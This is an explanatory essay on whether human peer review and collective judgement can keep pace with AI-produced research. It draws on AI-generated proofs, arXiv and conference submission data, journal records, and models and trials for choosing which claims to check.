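# Whether human collective intelligence can keep up with the knowledge AI systems produce

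## What it would mean for people to keep up

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group, with its institutions and tools, to find things out and judge them better than its members could alone. Science, courts and open-source software projects all depend on it. Until recently, people wrote nearly everything that such institutions had to judge. In September 2026, OpenAI ran some 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations for fluid flow, and published a 166-page solution along with a version that a computer could check. Two weeks later, the mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) had little doubt that the result was correct, but had learned very little from it.

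Keeping up would mean that groups of people can still judge and use knowledge when AI systems produce it faster than anyone can read it. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and science, where review is best documented, but anyone who has to approve a security patch or a policy analysis faces the same problem.

### Collective intelligence and AI-produced knowledge

*AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024), a review of the field, distinguishes several senses of "collective intelligence". One is the wisdom of crowds, in which the average of many people's independent judgements tends to be more accurate than the typical person's judgement. Another covers groups whose members talk to each other and adjust, such as a research team or the editors of Wikipedia. Psychologists also treat collective intelligence as a measurable trait of a group, the "c-factor", which predicts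 how well the group will do across many kinds of task. The c-factor is only weakly related to the average intelligence of the group's members or to the intelligence of its smartest member. It tends to be higher when members are more sensitive to one another and share the conversation more evenly. These findings come from groups of people and may not apply to groups with AI members, but they are a reason to doubt that adding a very capable member makes a group more capable by itself.

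Cui and Yasseri list five roles for AI in a group: assistant, teammate, coach, manager, and physical partner, such as a robot arm in a factory. In all five, the AI takes part in the group's work. OpenAI's agents fit none of these roles well, since they finished the job and left people to absorb the result. The review also raises the question of whether several agents driven by one language model add several members to the group or only one. This matters wherever people rely on a second opinion, because copies of a model can share its mistakes.

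AI-produced knowledge here means claims, proofs, analyses or code for which an AI system did most of the intellectual work. The boundary is blurry. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (2026), the blogger dynomight reports being around 50% more productive with AI while working in roughly the old way. That is still a person's mathematics done with a tool. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, counts as AI-produced. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge chose the approach and Anthropic's model Claude supplied key steps in which Alpöge was not yet expert.

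### Three standards

"Keeping up" can mean at least three things, and a society can manage one of them while failing at another.

The least demanding standard for keeping up is that society can tell which claims are correct. A stricter standard is that some people understand them, though not everyone has to, because nobody understands more than a small part of what their society knows. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) describes institutional knowledge as resting on chains of dependence, in which people hold their own field to the highest standard and judge whether others have done the same in theirs. If nobody understands a result, the people who use it cannot depend on another person's understanding of it.

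The remaining standard is that people still decide what happens with the claims. To meet it, a named person must be able to explain the work and must bear the consequences if it is wrong, rather than just sign it.

In mathematics the first two standards used to be met together, since only someone who followed a proof could check it. Checking could be slow. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that the way greengrocers stack oranges is the densest possible, and colleagues spent more than a decade checking it before they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI models could offer mathematicians a common language*. Checking was also fallible. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal told Live Science, in *'Proof by intimidation'*, that he suspects there are problems even in some of the better-known human proofs.

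A result can meet the first standard without meeting the second if it comes with a formal proof, written in a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution is an example. It came with a formal proof in Lean, the language most AI-produced formal proofs use. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the code passed and that the community seems to agree the result is right, but he also said that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much."

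That failure can keep people from putting a result to use. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the same problem, hoped that insight into the equations would give researchers a new toolkit for complicated fluids, and in time better models of turbulence and of lift on aircraft. Knowing only that the proof is correct provides none of that. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) makes the same point about 372 AI-produced papers that OpenAI released. He knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas could do all sorts of new things with them, some of practical value. He adds that AI models could do the understanding and applying as well. Someone content with that would drop the second standard and rely much more on the third.

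Software shows how the third can fail. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) considers organisations in which AI agents write code faster than people can review it. Reviewers then rely on automated test results, which take less effort to check, and gradually look less at the code itself. They still approve each change on their own authority, but they can no longer work out what it does or how it might fail, so nobody can answer for the code even if it works.

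It also matters which people decide. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the groundwork of particle physics, is mathematically well defined. It kept the 1,147 pages private while a committee of five physicists worked out what to do with them, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The committee accepted the proof in November, the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans reported that month. People were in charge throughout, but only five of them, and for some weeks the rest of the field could not read the proof.

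### The steps a claim passes through

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes what lies between a solution and shared knowledge. He starts from a naive goal, solving as many open problems as possible, and revises it as each shortcoming appears. Pursued alone, this goal yields many wrong proofs, so it must include checking. Checked proofs may still baffle everyone, so it must also include clear writing. Even a readable proof does little until other mathematicians digest it and build on it, and the best results eventually enter the textbooks in a cleaner form. Tao expects a backlog at every stage and calls the coming condition "proof abundance", whereas journals, prizes and hiring rules developed when proofs were scarce.

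Tao's chain describes mathematics, but other kinds of claims pass through similar steps. The table lists these steps in a more general form.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Everything that arrives | A shorter list of items that deserve a careful check |
| Verification | One item from that list | A verdict on whether the claim is true or the work sound |
| Digestion | A correct result | People who understand it and can teach and use it |
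| Pooling of judgements | The separate views of several people | One group view, such as a consensus, a panel score or a vote |
| Approval | The group view and a proposal to act on it | A decision, with a named person who answers for it |

Screening has to be quick, so it relies on surface signs and makes mistakes. In mathematics, the quality of the writing used to be one of the best signs. Tao told Live Science that a terrible mathematician would also write terribly and stress the wrong things, and that AI "has broken that signal." Verification takes far more work per item, and where people do it, the pace is limited by their review capacity, which is the number of items that competent people can examine carefully in a given time. Pooling depends more on the reviewers' independence than on their effort. Ten referees who consulted the same model may all make the same error, so their agreement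 is weak evidence that a result is correct.

In practice, claims skip steps or go through them out of order. Mathematicians reached a consensus on Navier–Stokes before anyone had digested the proof, and companies approve code every day that nobody will ever digest. Speeding up one step can also just move the backlog to the next. If computers verify proofs in hours but digestion takes as long as it always did, verified proofs will pile up waiting to be digested.

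### Simon, Jones and Chiang

The worry is older than AI that can do research. In a 1971 essay, the economist Herbert Simon observed that information consumes the attention of whoever receives it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints long extracts from the essay. Simon argued that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient, and he suggested that his friends work out what their newspaper cost them once they counted the hours spent reading it. The Navier–Stokes proof is a good modern example. NPR put the computing bill at roughly $6–10 million, which leaves out the weeks that specialists have since spent trying to understand the proof.

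Simon drew a design rule from this. A computer or a new office reduces the load on everyone else only if it absorbs more of the information they used to receive than it produces. By that test, an AI system that gives busy specialists 166 dense pages adds to their load, while a proof checker that takes in a long formal proof and returns one verdict can lighten it. Simon was fairly relaxed about overload in general, and recommended his father's rule never to sign in the presence of a salesman, because waiting a day gives slow thinkers time to find the flaw in an argument. Waiting helps less if more new arguments arrive each day.

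In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that education imposes a second limit. People are born knowing nothing and learn at a limited rate, while the amount they must learn to reach the frontier keeps growing. Inventors respond by training for longer and specialising more narrowly, which forces them to work in teams. In US patent data, Jones found that the average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the century. The age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade, and inventors working alone became less likely to switch fields between patents. The age figures are the weakest evidence, because Jones found birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and those inventors were not a random sample.

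Jones was explaining why productivity growth had not accelerated through the twentieth century despite an enormous expansion in research effort, but his mechanism applies as much to people who judge ideas as to inventors. A specialist can check claims within one field, but an AI-produced argument that draws on four fields may need four specialists, who then have to understand one another.

Chiang (2000) imagined the end point in "Catching crumbs from the table", a one-page story for the journal *Nature*. Its narrator, a journal editor, notes that 25 years have passed since anyone submitted original research. Enhanced "metahumans" now make the discoveries and share them by a direct neural link that ordinary brains cannot use. Some human scientists have quit. The rest practise hermeneutics, which means deciphering translations of metahuman papers, taking metahuman devices apart to learn the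 physics inside, and pointing detectors at a metahuman collider under the Gobi Desert. The editor defends this work as real science, partly because people might spot applications that metahumans would never think to look for. Mathematicians now working through AI-produced proofs are doing something close to deciphering metahuman papers. Unlike Chiang's scientists, they can ask the system for a better explanation, and Tao expects AI writing about proofs to improve considerably.

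### A fixed bottleneck, or a growing capacity

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) state the pessimistic thesis most plainly in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that the cost of having a machine carry out a task falls exponentially as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of having a person check it hardly falls, because checking depends on human time and experience. The "measurability gap", the difference between what AI agents can carry out and what people can afford to check, therefore keeps widening, and human checking limits how much value anyone can safely get from AI. As evidence, they point out that users can check the first widely sold AI products, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, in seconds. They don't think using AI to check AI solves the problem, because the checker can share the blind spots of the system it checks.

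The argument is a theoretical model, and nearly everything in it depends on the assumption that checking stays expensive. Catalini and colleagues hold that societies can avoid this by expanding verification alongside AI, through better tools for observing what agents do, simulated practice for people who check, and liability rules that make firms pay for failures.

On the optimistic thesis, AI does much of that expanding itself. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) suggests that AI agents could support a group's memory, bring in more varied reasoning, and check facts at scale by gathering evidence and tracing images to their origin. These are prospects more than findings. Formal proof offers firmer support. Hales's colleagues needed over a decade to check his proof, whereas the Lean checker passed the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day of its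 announcement, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reported. At least for claims that can be written in a formal language like Lean, checking no longer depends on how fast people read.

dynomight accepts that a person who insists on understanding the mathematics can only go so fast, however good AI gets, but guesses that work could go a lot faster than it does now with a human brain still in the loop. No one has measured how much faster. Speed is also not the only concern. Brookings' *AI is changing the physics of collective intelligence* warns that some of the new tools will help groups solve problems, while others could quietly erode the relationships and institutions that make joint work possible.

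Tao has offered a rule of thumb by which each thesis applies to different fields. He says in The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math* that the amount of AI one can use productively before the output turns to slop is roughly proportional to how strict the verification is. Formal mathematics can therefore use a great deal of AI. Economic forecasts and legal briefs have no equivalent of Lean, so there the optimists have to rely on AI reviewers, whose mistakes somebody would need to catch.

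## How much is being submitted and who is left to read it

Research publishing is the easiest place to measure the gap between how much is submitted and how much people can read, because repositories, conferences and journals count their submissions and often their reviewers. These counts combine papers produced by AI with papers that people wrote with a little help from it, but somebody has to look at both.

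arXiv, the largest repository of preprints (papers posted before any journal has reviewed them), has the longest record. Volunteer moderators glance at each submission to see whether it is real research and in the right category, so arXiv does screening and leaves verification to others. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the totals for three Septembers: 9,869 submissions in 2016, 20,569 in 2024 and 40,363 in 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two, which means that growth went from about 10% a year to about 40%. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) puts the number of moderators at 150 to 300. If they shared the work evenly, each would have had somewhere between 135 and 270 papers to look at that month.

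The Insider (2026) reports that arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years. AI tools are one cause, but some of the growth comes from more people studying AI.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose a journal with no backlog starts receiving 120 papers a month, and its reviewers can finish 100. The backlog grows by 20 papers a month, reaching 240 after one year and 1,200 after five, when a new paper has to wait a year for its turn. It keeps growing as long as submissions exceed completed reviews, because a longer queue does not make reviewers any faster. Five more reviews a month would only slow the growth to 15 papers a month. If submissions grow by 40% a year, a journal that can just keep up today will need almost twice the reviewing capacity in two years.

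In practice, institutions limit the queue by turning papers away unread, recruiting more reviewers, or spending less time on each paper. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) describes a journal that rejected a bioinformatics manuscript without review, explaining that submissions had risen dramatically and that "our current reviewing capacity has not been able to keep pace." Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for a single journal in the previous six months and was declining more requests than ever. One letter from an unnamed journal can't show how common such rejections are.

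### More reviewers at AAAI-26

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs one of the largest AI conferences. Its 2026 meeting received nearly 29,000 submissions, about double the year before, and AAAI tripled its review committee to 28,000 people, according to Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* That is about one submission per committee member, down from roughly 1.6 the year before.

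The actual workload was higher, since each paper needs several reviewers, but it was still modest because the number of reviewers more than kept pace with submissions. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first phase matched 22,495 papers to 24,854 reviewers. Each paper got three ordinary committee members and one senior member. That makes 67,485 ordinary reviews, or 2.7 per person, and 3.6 assignments per person if the senior members' work is included.

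What the headcount leaves open is how good each review was. When a committee triples in a year, at least two-thirds of its members were not on it the year before. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, worry that growth of this kind forces conferences to recruit less experienced reviewers, and Verma notes that much of the work falls on unpaid graduate students and junior academics. Some reviews may never have arrived. Although the organisers assigned three committee members to each paper, the programme chairs, Jenkins and Taylor (2026), in *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference*, promise only that every paper received at least two human reviews. (Each paper in full review also got one labelled AI review, which replaced no human reviewer.)

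Some of the new reviewers were authors who had submitted papers. One of the three committee members on each paper was a "reciprocal" reviewer, an author who reviews other people's papers in return for having their own reviewed. This arrangement lets review capacity grow automatically with submissions only if the authors are competent to review. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, found that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author on its reviewing committee, so those papers added to the work without adding a reviewer.

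### Five years of records from one journal

The most detailed look inside a review process comes from the management journal *Organization Science*, whose editors analysed their own files. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examines 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 onwards. The files include everything the journal rejected, which a study of published papers would miss.

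Submissions were 42% higher in January 2024–November 2025 than in January 2022–November 2023. The earlier period includes ChatGPT's first year, so the two periods don't cleanly separate before and after its release. The number of papers with little or no AI writing fell, while papers with more AI writing offset that drop and accounted for all of the growth. The editors conclude that AI caused most of the rise, but the shift toward AI writing doesn't prove this by itself, because some authors would have submitted anyway and merely switched to writing with AI.

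Better evidence comes from comparing business schools. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking schools by their output in selected journals, and some schools responded by publishing much more in them. After ChatGPT arrived, those schools increased their submissions more than schools with similar earlier records, and the increase came from papers with AI writing. The editors call their measure of incentives noisy, but the result fits their view that people use AI to produce more papers when their careers depend on how many they publish.

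Readability fell too. The average abstract scored 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than in January 2021 on Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on words per sentence and syllables per word. The editors treat the score as a measure of writing quality, but the formula doesn't measure meaning. Abstracts with more AI writing also had less hedging, fewer passive verbs and more specific detail. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found longer words and lower readability outside this journal as well, across four collections of preprint abstracts. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 21.36 million abstracts and found that vocabulary became sharply more complex in 2024, especially among authors working in non-English-speaking countries.

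All the journal's AI figures depend on Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote. In an independent test, it wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand human texts and missed between 0.5% and 4% of AI texts, but the AI texts came from models that are now more than a year old. The editors don't trust its score for any single paper, so they report only totals, with the two years before ChatGPT as a baseline. They scored mainly abstracts, after checking on 230 manuscripts that the abstract is a fair guide to the rest. Pangram assesses only the writing, so a paper would score close to zero if a researcher had an AI run the whole analysis and then wrote it up by hand.

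The editors' decisions after ChatGPT's release differed a good deal with the score:

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The 3.2% may rise, because 46 of the 144 most heavily AI-written papers that went to reviewers had no recorded rejection or invitation to revise. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI writing and rejection was no longer statistically significant. So authors with weaker papers probably use AI more, and it is less clear that AI makes a given author's papers worse.

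Human screening continued to work, but it took many more people. The journal went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to about 60. All of them are volunteers, and some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year.

Reviewers have started using AI too, and by early 2026 over 30% of the journal's reviews showed some AI writing. The editors compared reviews of the same manuscript and allowed for each reviewer's usual habits. Reviews with more AI writing were much harder to read and focused more on theory and less on data. They had no detectable effect on whether a paper was rejected, and the editors suspect that they and their colleagues ignore such reviews and rely on the human ones. If so, counting completed reviews overstates review capacity, because some of those reviews don't help editors decide.

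### Why fluent prose stopped being a useful sign

An editor with 250 manuscripts a year has to judge many of them quickly, but can no longer rely on the quality of the writing, which Tao said AI had ruined as a signal. Fluent prose was a useful sign only while weak authors had to work harder than strong ones to produce it, and language models let both produce it with almost no effort.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, measured the effect of AI help using 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (mostly for social science). To detect AI help, they compared the words in abstracts from before 2023 with the words GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, used when it rewrote them. They measured the complexity of the writing with the Flesch readability score, reversed so that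 a higher score meant more complex writing. As a proxy for quality, they checked whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI help, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in 7,243 submissions to ICLR's 2024 conference, where the researchers could use reviewers' scores. An editor who can't tell which papers had AI help therefore learns little from the complexity of the writing.

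Publication within 18 months is a crude measure of quality, because good papers can take longer than that. The data also predate today's much better models. The *Organization Science* records suggest that heavy use of AI writing is, for now, a sign of a weak paper, but editors can use that sign only while they can recognise the style. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may judge papers by the author's reputation and university instead. That would hurt the people who stand to gain most from AI writing help, such as scientists who don't write in their first language.

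They also estimated that authors posted more papers after they began using AI: 36% more on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. These figures are much less reliable. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) point out in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that the estimate dates the start of AI use to the first month in which the detector flags one of an author's papers. If each paper has a probability *p* of being flagged, a month with *n* papers contains at least one flag with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, so busy months are more likely to count as the start. The months before the start contain no flagged papers by definition, so they tend to be quiet, and output seems to rise afterwards even if nothing has changed.

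Renault and colleagues rebuilt the arXiv analysis and found an average rise in output of about 43%. They still found a rise of about 35% when they flagged papers at random, and about 45% when they flagged papers containing ordinary words such as "data". This design therefore cannot measure how much AI raises an individual's output. The criticism does not affect the finding about complex prose or arXiv's monthly totals.

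*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) tracks changes in the language of papers, from words common in AI-generated text to the density of technical terms, and concludes that AI's systemic impact on research remains limited. That may well be true of what papers contain, but a large number of new papers takes just as long to read even if they look much like the old ones.

### Rationing by caps

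Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two papers a month. Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit to how many papers one person could write, and moderators restricted the few who far exceeded it. AI has removed that limit, and the cap is a temporary measure while arXiv improves its moderation. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers, which take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time and delay everyone else's papers by days or weeks.

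Rejected papers count towards the limit, since they take up moderators' time too. But a joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get round the limit by taking turns to upload.

Submissions to arXiv kept rising despite the cap, reaching a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, and the daily rate rose by only about 1%. It would have risen by nearly 3% on the recent trend, so the cap may have slowed growth slightly, though a single month is poor evidence. A limit per person also doesn't prevent growth that comes from more people submitting.

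Under ICLR's rules for 2027, no author may appear on more than 20 papers, and authors who have never published at a major AI conference may submit only one paper without a qualified reviewer among its authors. The organisers argue that expert reviewers were already scarce in a fast-growing field before AI could produce "paper-shaped objects" for people unable to check them.

The 20-paper limit will affect few authors, because fewer than 0.2% exceeded it the year before. The rule for newcomers will have a wider effect. About 40% of the 2026 papers without a qualified reviewer, or roughly 8% of all submissions, came from authors who had submitted several, and ICLR expected more such papers in 2027. These papers also seemed weaker on average, since the organisers rejected a quarter of them without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee.

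The objection to the rule is that it limits newcomers even though established researchers also contribute to the surge in submissions. ICLR's organisers say that many of the newcomers' papers were excellent, and admit that the rule may hurt junior researchers with a backlog of good work and established scientists from other fields. The rule also gives newcomers a reason to offer authorship to senior researchers who had no part in the work, because having a qualified co-author lifts the limit.

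Even a cap that applies equally to everyone can hurt junior researchers most. If a conference rejects a paper because one of its authors is over the limit, a student co-author may lose their only submission, while a professor loses one of many. ICLR cited this risk as a reason for not setting its general limit lower. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (Cao et al., 2025) proposes a method for choosing which papers to reject and reports that it is fairer than existing ones, including the one used by CVPR 2025, a large computer-vision conference. A better method would not help newcomers at ICLR, who can't earn more submissions by offering to review until they have published at a major conference.

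## Choosing which claims get a careful check

Caps slow the arrival of papers, but somebody still has to decide which ones to check carefully. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) warns that only a small fraction of the claims AI agents produce can get human attention. A field learns more from that fraction if its members choose it well.

### A model of two-stage review

*Epistemic Throughput* (Lei You, 2026) mathematically models how a group chooses which claims to check carefully. The group first screens many items quickly, for instance by skimming abstracts, and scores each one. It then uses its limited checking time on the items with the highest scores. "Epistemic throughput" is the most the group can learn this way in a given period, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

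The model has four main quantities:

- *K* is the number of items the group screens.
- *B* is the number it can check carefully.
- *p* is the share of all items that are worth checking, because a careful check would teach the group something.
- *J* is how much an item's score reveals, on average and in bits, about whether that item is worth checking.

In the model, every check of a worthwhile item yields the same amount of information on average, and a check of any other item yields none. Throughput therefore depends on what share of the checked items are worthwhile. If the group picks at random, that share is *p*. Lei You proves that no way of using the scores can push it above

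*p* + √(ln 2 / 2) × √(*JK*/*B*).

Suppose 10,000 papers arrive, reviewers have time to check 100, and 2% of the papers are worth checking (*K* = 10,000, *B* = 100, *p* = 0.02). Suppose also that the screen is very weak, supplying *J* = 0.001 bits per paper when a perfect screen would supply about 0.14. Choosing 100 papers at random would find about 2 worth checking, while the bound allows up to about 21.

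The bound is far too high here because of one step in its proof. The decision to check a paper can't contain more information about the paper's worth than the score does, which is *J* bits per screened paper. Since reviewers check only one paper in a hundred, that comes to at most 0.1 bits per checked paper. Lei You then uses a general inequality to convert bits into a change in the share, and this inequality is loose when worthwhile items are rare. Calculating directly how far 0.1 bits can raise a share of 2% gives a ceiling of about 9%.

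Ranking papers by score may not get even that far. When screening is weak, checking the top-scoring items makes the worthwhile share roughly

*p* + *m* × √(2 ln 2 × *p*(1 − *p*) × *J*),

where *m* is how far the average checked item's score lies above the average of all scores, in standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top 1% have an *m* of 2.67, and reviewers find 3 or 4 worthwhile papers in their 100 (3.4 by the formula). Screening 20,000 papers instead of 10,000 lets them take the top 0.5%, but *m* only rises to 2.89 and the yield to 3.5. Doubling the number of careful checks to 200 would help much more, raising the yield from 3.4 papers to about 6.5.

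### Why a few extreme scores help

A bell-curve screen slightly raises or lowers the estimate for each of the 10,000 papers. Most of these adjustments are wasted because they apply to papers that nobody was going to check anyway.

Now suppose a screen flags 1% of papers and treats the rest alike, and 9% of the flagged papers are worthwhile. This screen also supplies about 0.001 bits per paper on average, but nearly all of that information concerns the 100 papers that reviewers will read. They find 9 worthwhile papers, which is about the most any screen with this *J* allows.

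Scores can also have a heavy tail, meaning that very high values are rare but much less rare than on a bell curve. One of Lei You's examples is the Pareto distribution, often used to describe large fortunes. With a Pareto exponent of 4, the top 1% have an *m* of about 6.1, and doubling the pool raises it to 7.8. The formula then gives roughly 5 worthwhile papers in 100 before the doubling and 6 after it. As the pool grows, *m* rises as a power of *K*/*B*, whereas for a bell curve it rises only with the square root of the logarithm of *K*/*B*. Editors should therefore stop paying for more screening if doubling the pool doesn't noticeably improve the best few candidates.

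### Gaming, duplicates and neglected work

The proofs assume that authors don't respond to the screen. In practice, authors who know what a screen rewards can supply it, which lowers *J*. Fluent prose lost its value as a sign of quality in much this way. Screens that give a few extreme scores may be especially tempting to game, because an author who fakes one such score is almost certain of a place among the 100.

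The model also treats items as independent. If someone uses an AI system to write 50 papers from one flawed dataset, all 50 may score highly for the same reason and take up half the checks, even though checking one would have exposed the flaw they share.

The model covers a single period, so it misses a problem that appears only over time. If a screen undervalues unfashionable work, nobody checks that work, so nobody finds out that the screen was wrong. Reviewers can guard against this by choosing some papers at random. In the bell-curve example, replacing the ten lowest-ranked of the 100 checks with random picks would reduce the number of worthwhile papers checked by only about 0.1 on average. The loss grows as the screen improves, because random picks then displace better papers.

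*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) builds random checks into a related model. Its score estimates whether an answer is correct, rather than whether it is worth checking, and determines whether to accept the answer, reject it, or check it carefully. Suppose that wrongly accepting an answer is as bad as doing ten careful checks, and wrongly rejecting one is as bad as doing five. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the best policy is to accept answers above 90%, reject those below 20%, and check everything in between. A screen saves work only if it often gives scores near 0% or 100%, which Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness.

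Their algorithm also checks a few of the items it would otherwise accept or reject on the score alone, and it adjusts the two thresholds according to the errors it finds. It keeps both kinds of error close to chosen limits without assuming anything about the screen or where the items come from. In tests on mathematics problems and puzzles, it was nearly as accurate as checking everything carefully, with far fewer checks. But the algorithm doesn't limit the total number of careful checks. If item authors learn to fool the screen, it raises the acceptance threshold and sends more items to the reviewers, who may not have time for them.

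### Markets, thresholds and anomalies

*The Verification Bottleneck*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, proposes using prediction markets, statistical thresholds and anomaly detection together to choose which claims to check. It calls this "epistemic triage".

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a claim holds up, and the price serves as an estimate of the claim's probability. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues tested this in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. They had 162 researchers bet on which of 41 online social science experiments from the journal PNAS would give the same result if repeated with new participants. They then repeated the 12 experiments with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 chosen at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12. With so few studies, the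 team called this only "suggestive" evidence of a difference.

The two random picks gave every study some chance of being tested. If traders knew that only the extremes would be tested, they would have no reason to bet on the other studies.

Holzmeister and colleagues also point out that market prices can't be used to choose which claims to check until someone has decided what the checks are for. A funder looking for errors would pick the claims with the lowest prices, and a company looking for results to build on might pick those with the highest. Someone who wants to learn as much as possible should pick claims priced near 50%, where a decisive check yields about one bit of information. At 90% it yields less than half a bit, because the answer is already fairly clear.

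Larger projects found that human forecasts are useful but far from reliable. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four earlier forecasting projects, and Twardy (2021) reports that their prediction markets were 73% accurate across 103 replications. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* covers 3,000 papers. One team ran prediction markets on them, and another organised structured group discussions. Both methods reached a median AUC of 0.76 on the 37 claims that had independent replications. The AUC is the probability that a claim that replicated was scored higher than one that failed, so guessing gives 0.5.

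The AUC lets us apply these forecasts to the worked example, where the weak bell-curve screen has an AUC of about 0.57. If a screen with an AUC of 0.76 ranked the same 10,000 papers, again with bell-curve scores, reviewers would find about 17 worthwhile papers in the 100 they check. That figure is optimistic, because roughly half of the claims in such projects replicate, and forecasters may find it much harder to spot the 2% that matter in a large set of papers. Even so, it suggests that improving a screen helps far more than adding papers to it.

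Replication Index's *Prediction Markets of Replicability* objects that the markets in an early replication project did no significantly better than always betting on failure. This is a fair criticism of accuracy figures, which can look good whenever most claims fail. It matters less for choosing which claims to check, because always betting on failure gives every claim the same score and so can't pick out 100 of them.

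Cost is a more serious problem. The 162 traders made 4,412 trades on 41 studies, or over 100 per study, and each trader started with tokens worth $50. That is an expensive way to decide which preprints to read, though it may be cheap compared with repeating an experiment on a thousand people. The forecasts also don't replace the checks. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* that running a replication reveals much more about a finding than forecasting does.

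Programs could score claims for almost nothing, but their record is mixed. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, tested several automated methods, including markets in which bots did the trading, and none could separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit organisation that studies research credibility, then ran a public competition in three rounds. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* compares the fifth of claims that the programs scored highest with the fifth they scored lowest:

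| Screen | Claims with a known outcome | Replication rate, highest v. lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Market of 162 researchers | 26 | 83% v. 33% |
| Programs, round 1 | 132 | 4 percentage points apart |
| Programs, round 2 | 130 | 78% v. 33% |
| Programs, round 3 | 41 | 61% v. 29% |

*Predicting Replicability Challenge* puts the median AUC at 0.53 in the first round and 0.66 in the second. In the worked example, a program with an AUC of 0.66 would find about 8 worthwhile papers in 100. In the last round, only 8 of the 15 teams did better than a program that gives every claim a 50% chance. That round used health studies, while the earlier ones used social science, so the programs may not transfer well between fields, but 41 claims are too few to be sure.

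The programs' scores are also too close to the middle for screening to save many careful checks. In the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, scores centred on about 0.6 for claims that replicated and 0.5 for claims that failed, with a large overlap. The policy of accepting claims that score above 90% and rejecting those below 20% would still send most of these claims to a careful check.

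All of these trials used studies that people had published, often years earlier. In *Can LLM Prediction Markets Separate Novel Research from Noise?*, Takagi instead had five AI agents bet on 17 claims generated by an autonomous AI research agent. Their forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.177, against 0.250 for always answering 50%. This is weak evidence, because there were only 17 claims and a constant forecast can also beat 0.250 when most of the claims are true or most are false. If 14 of the 17 were true, for example, answering 82% every time would give an error of 0.145.

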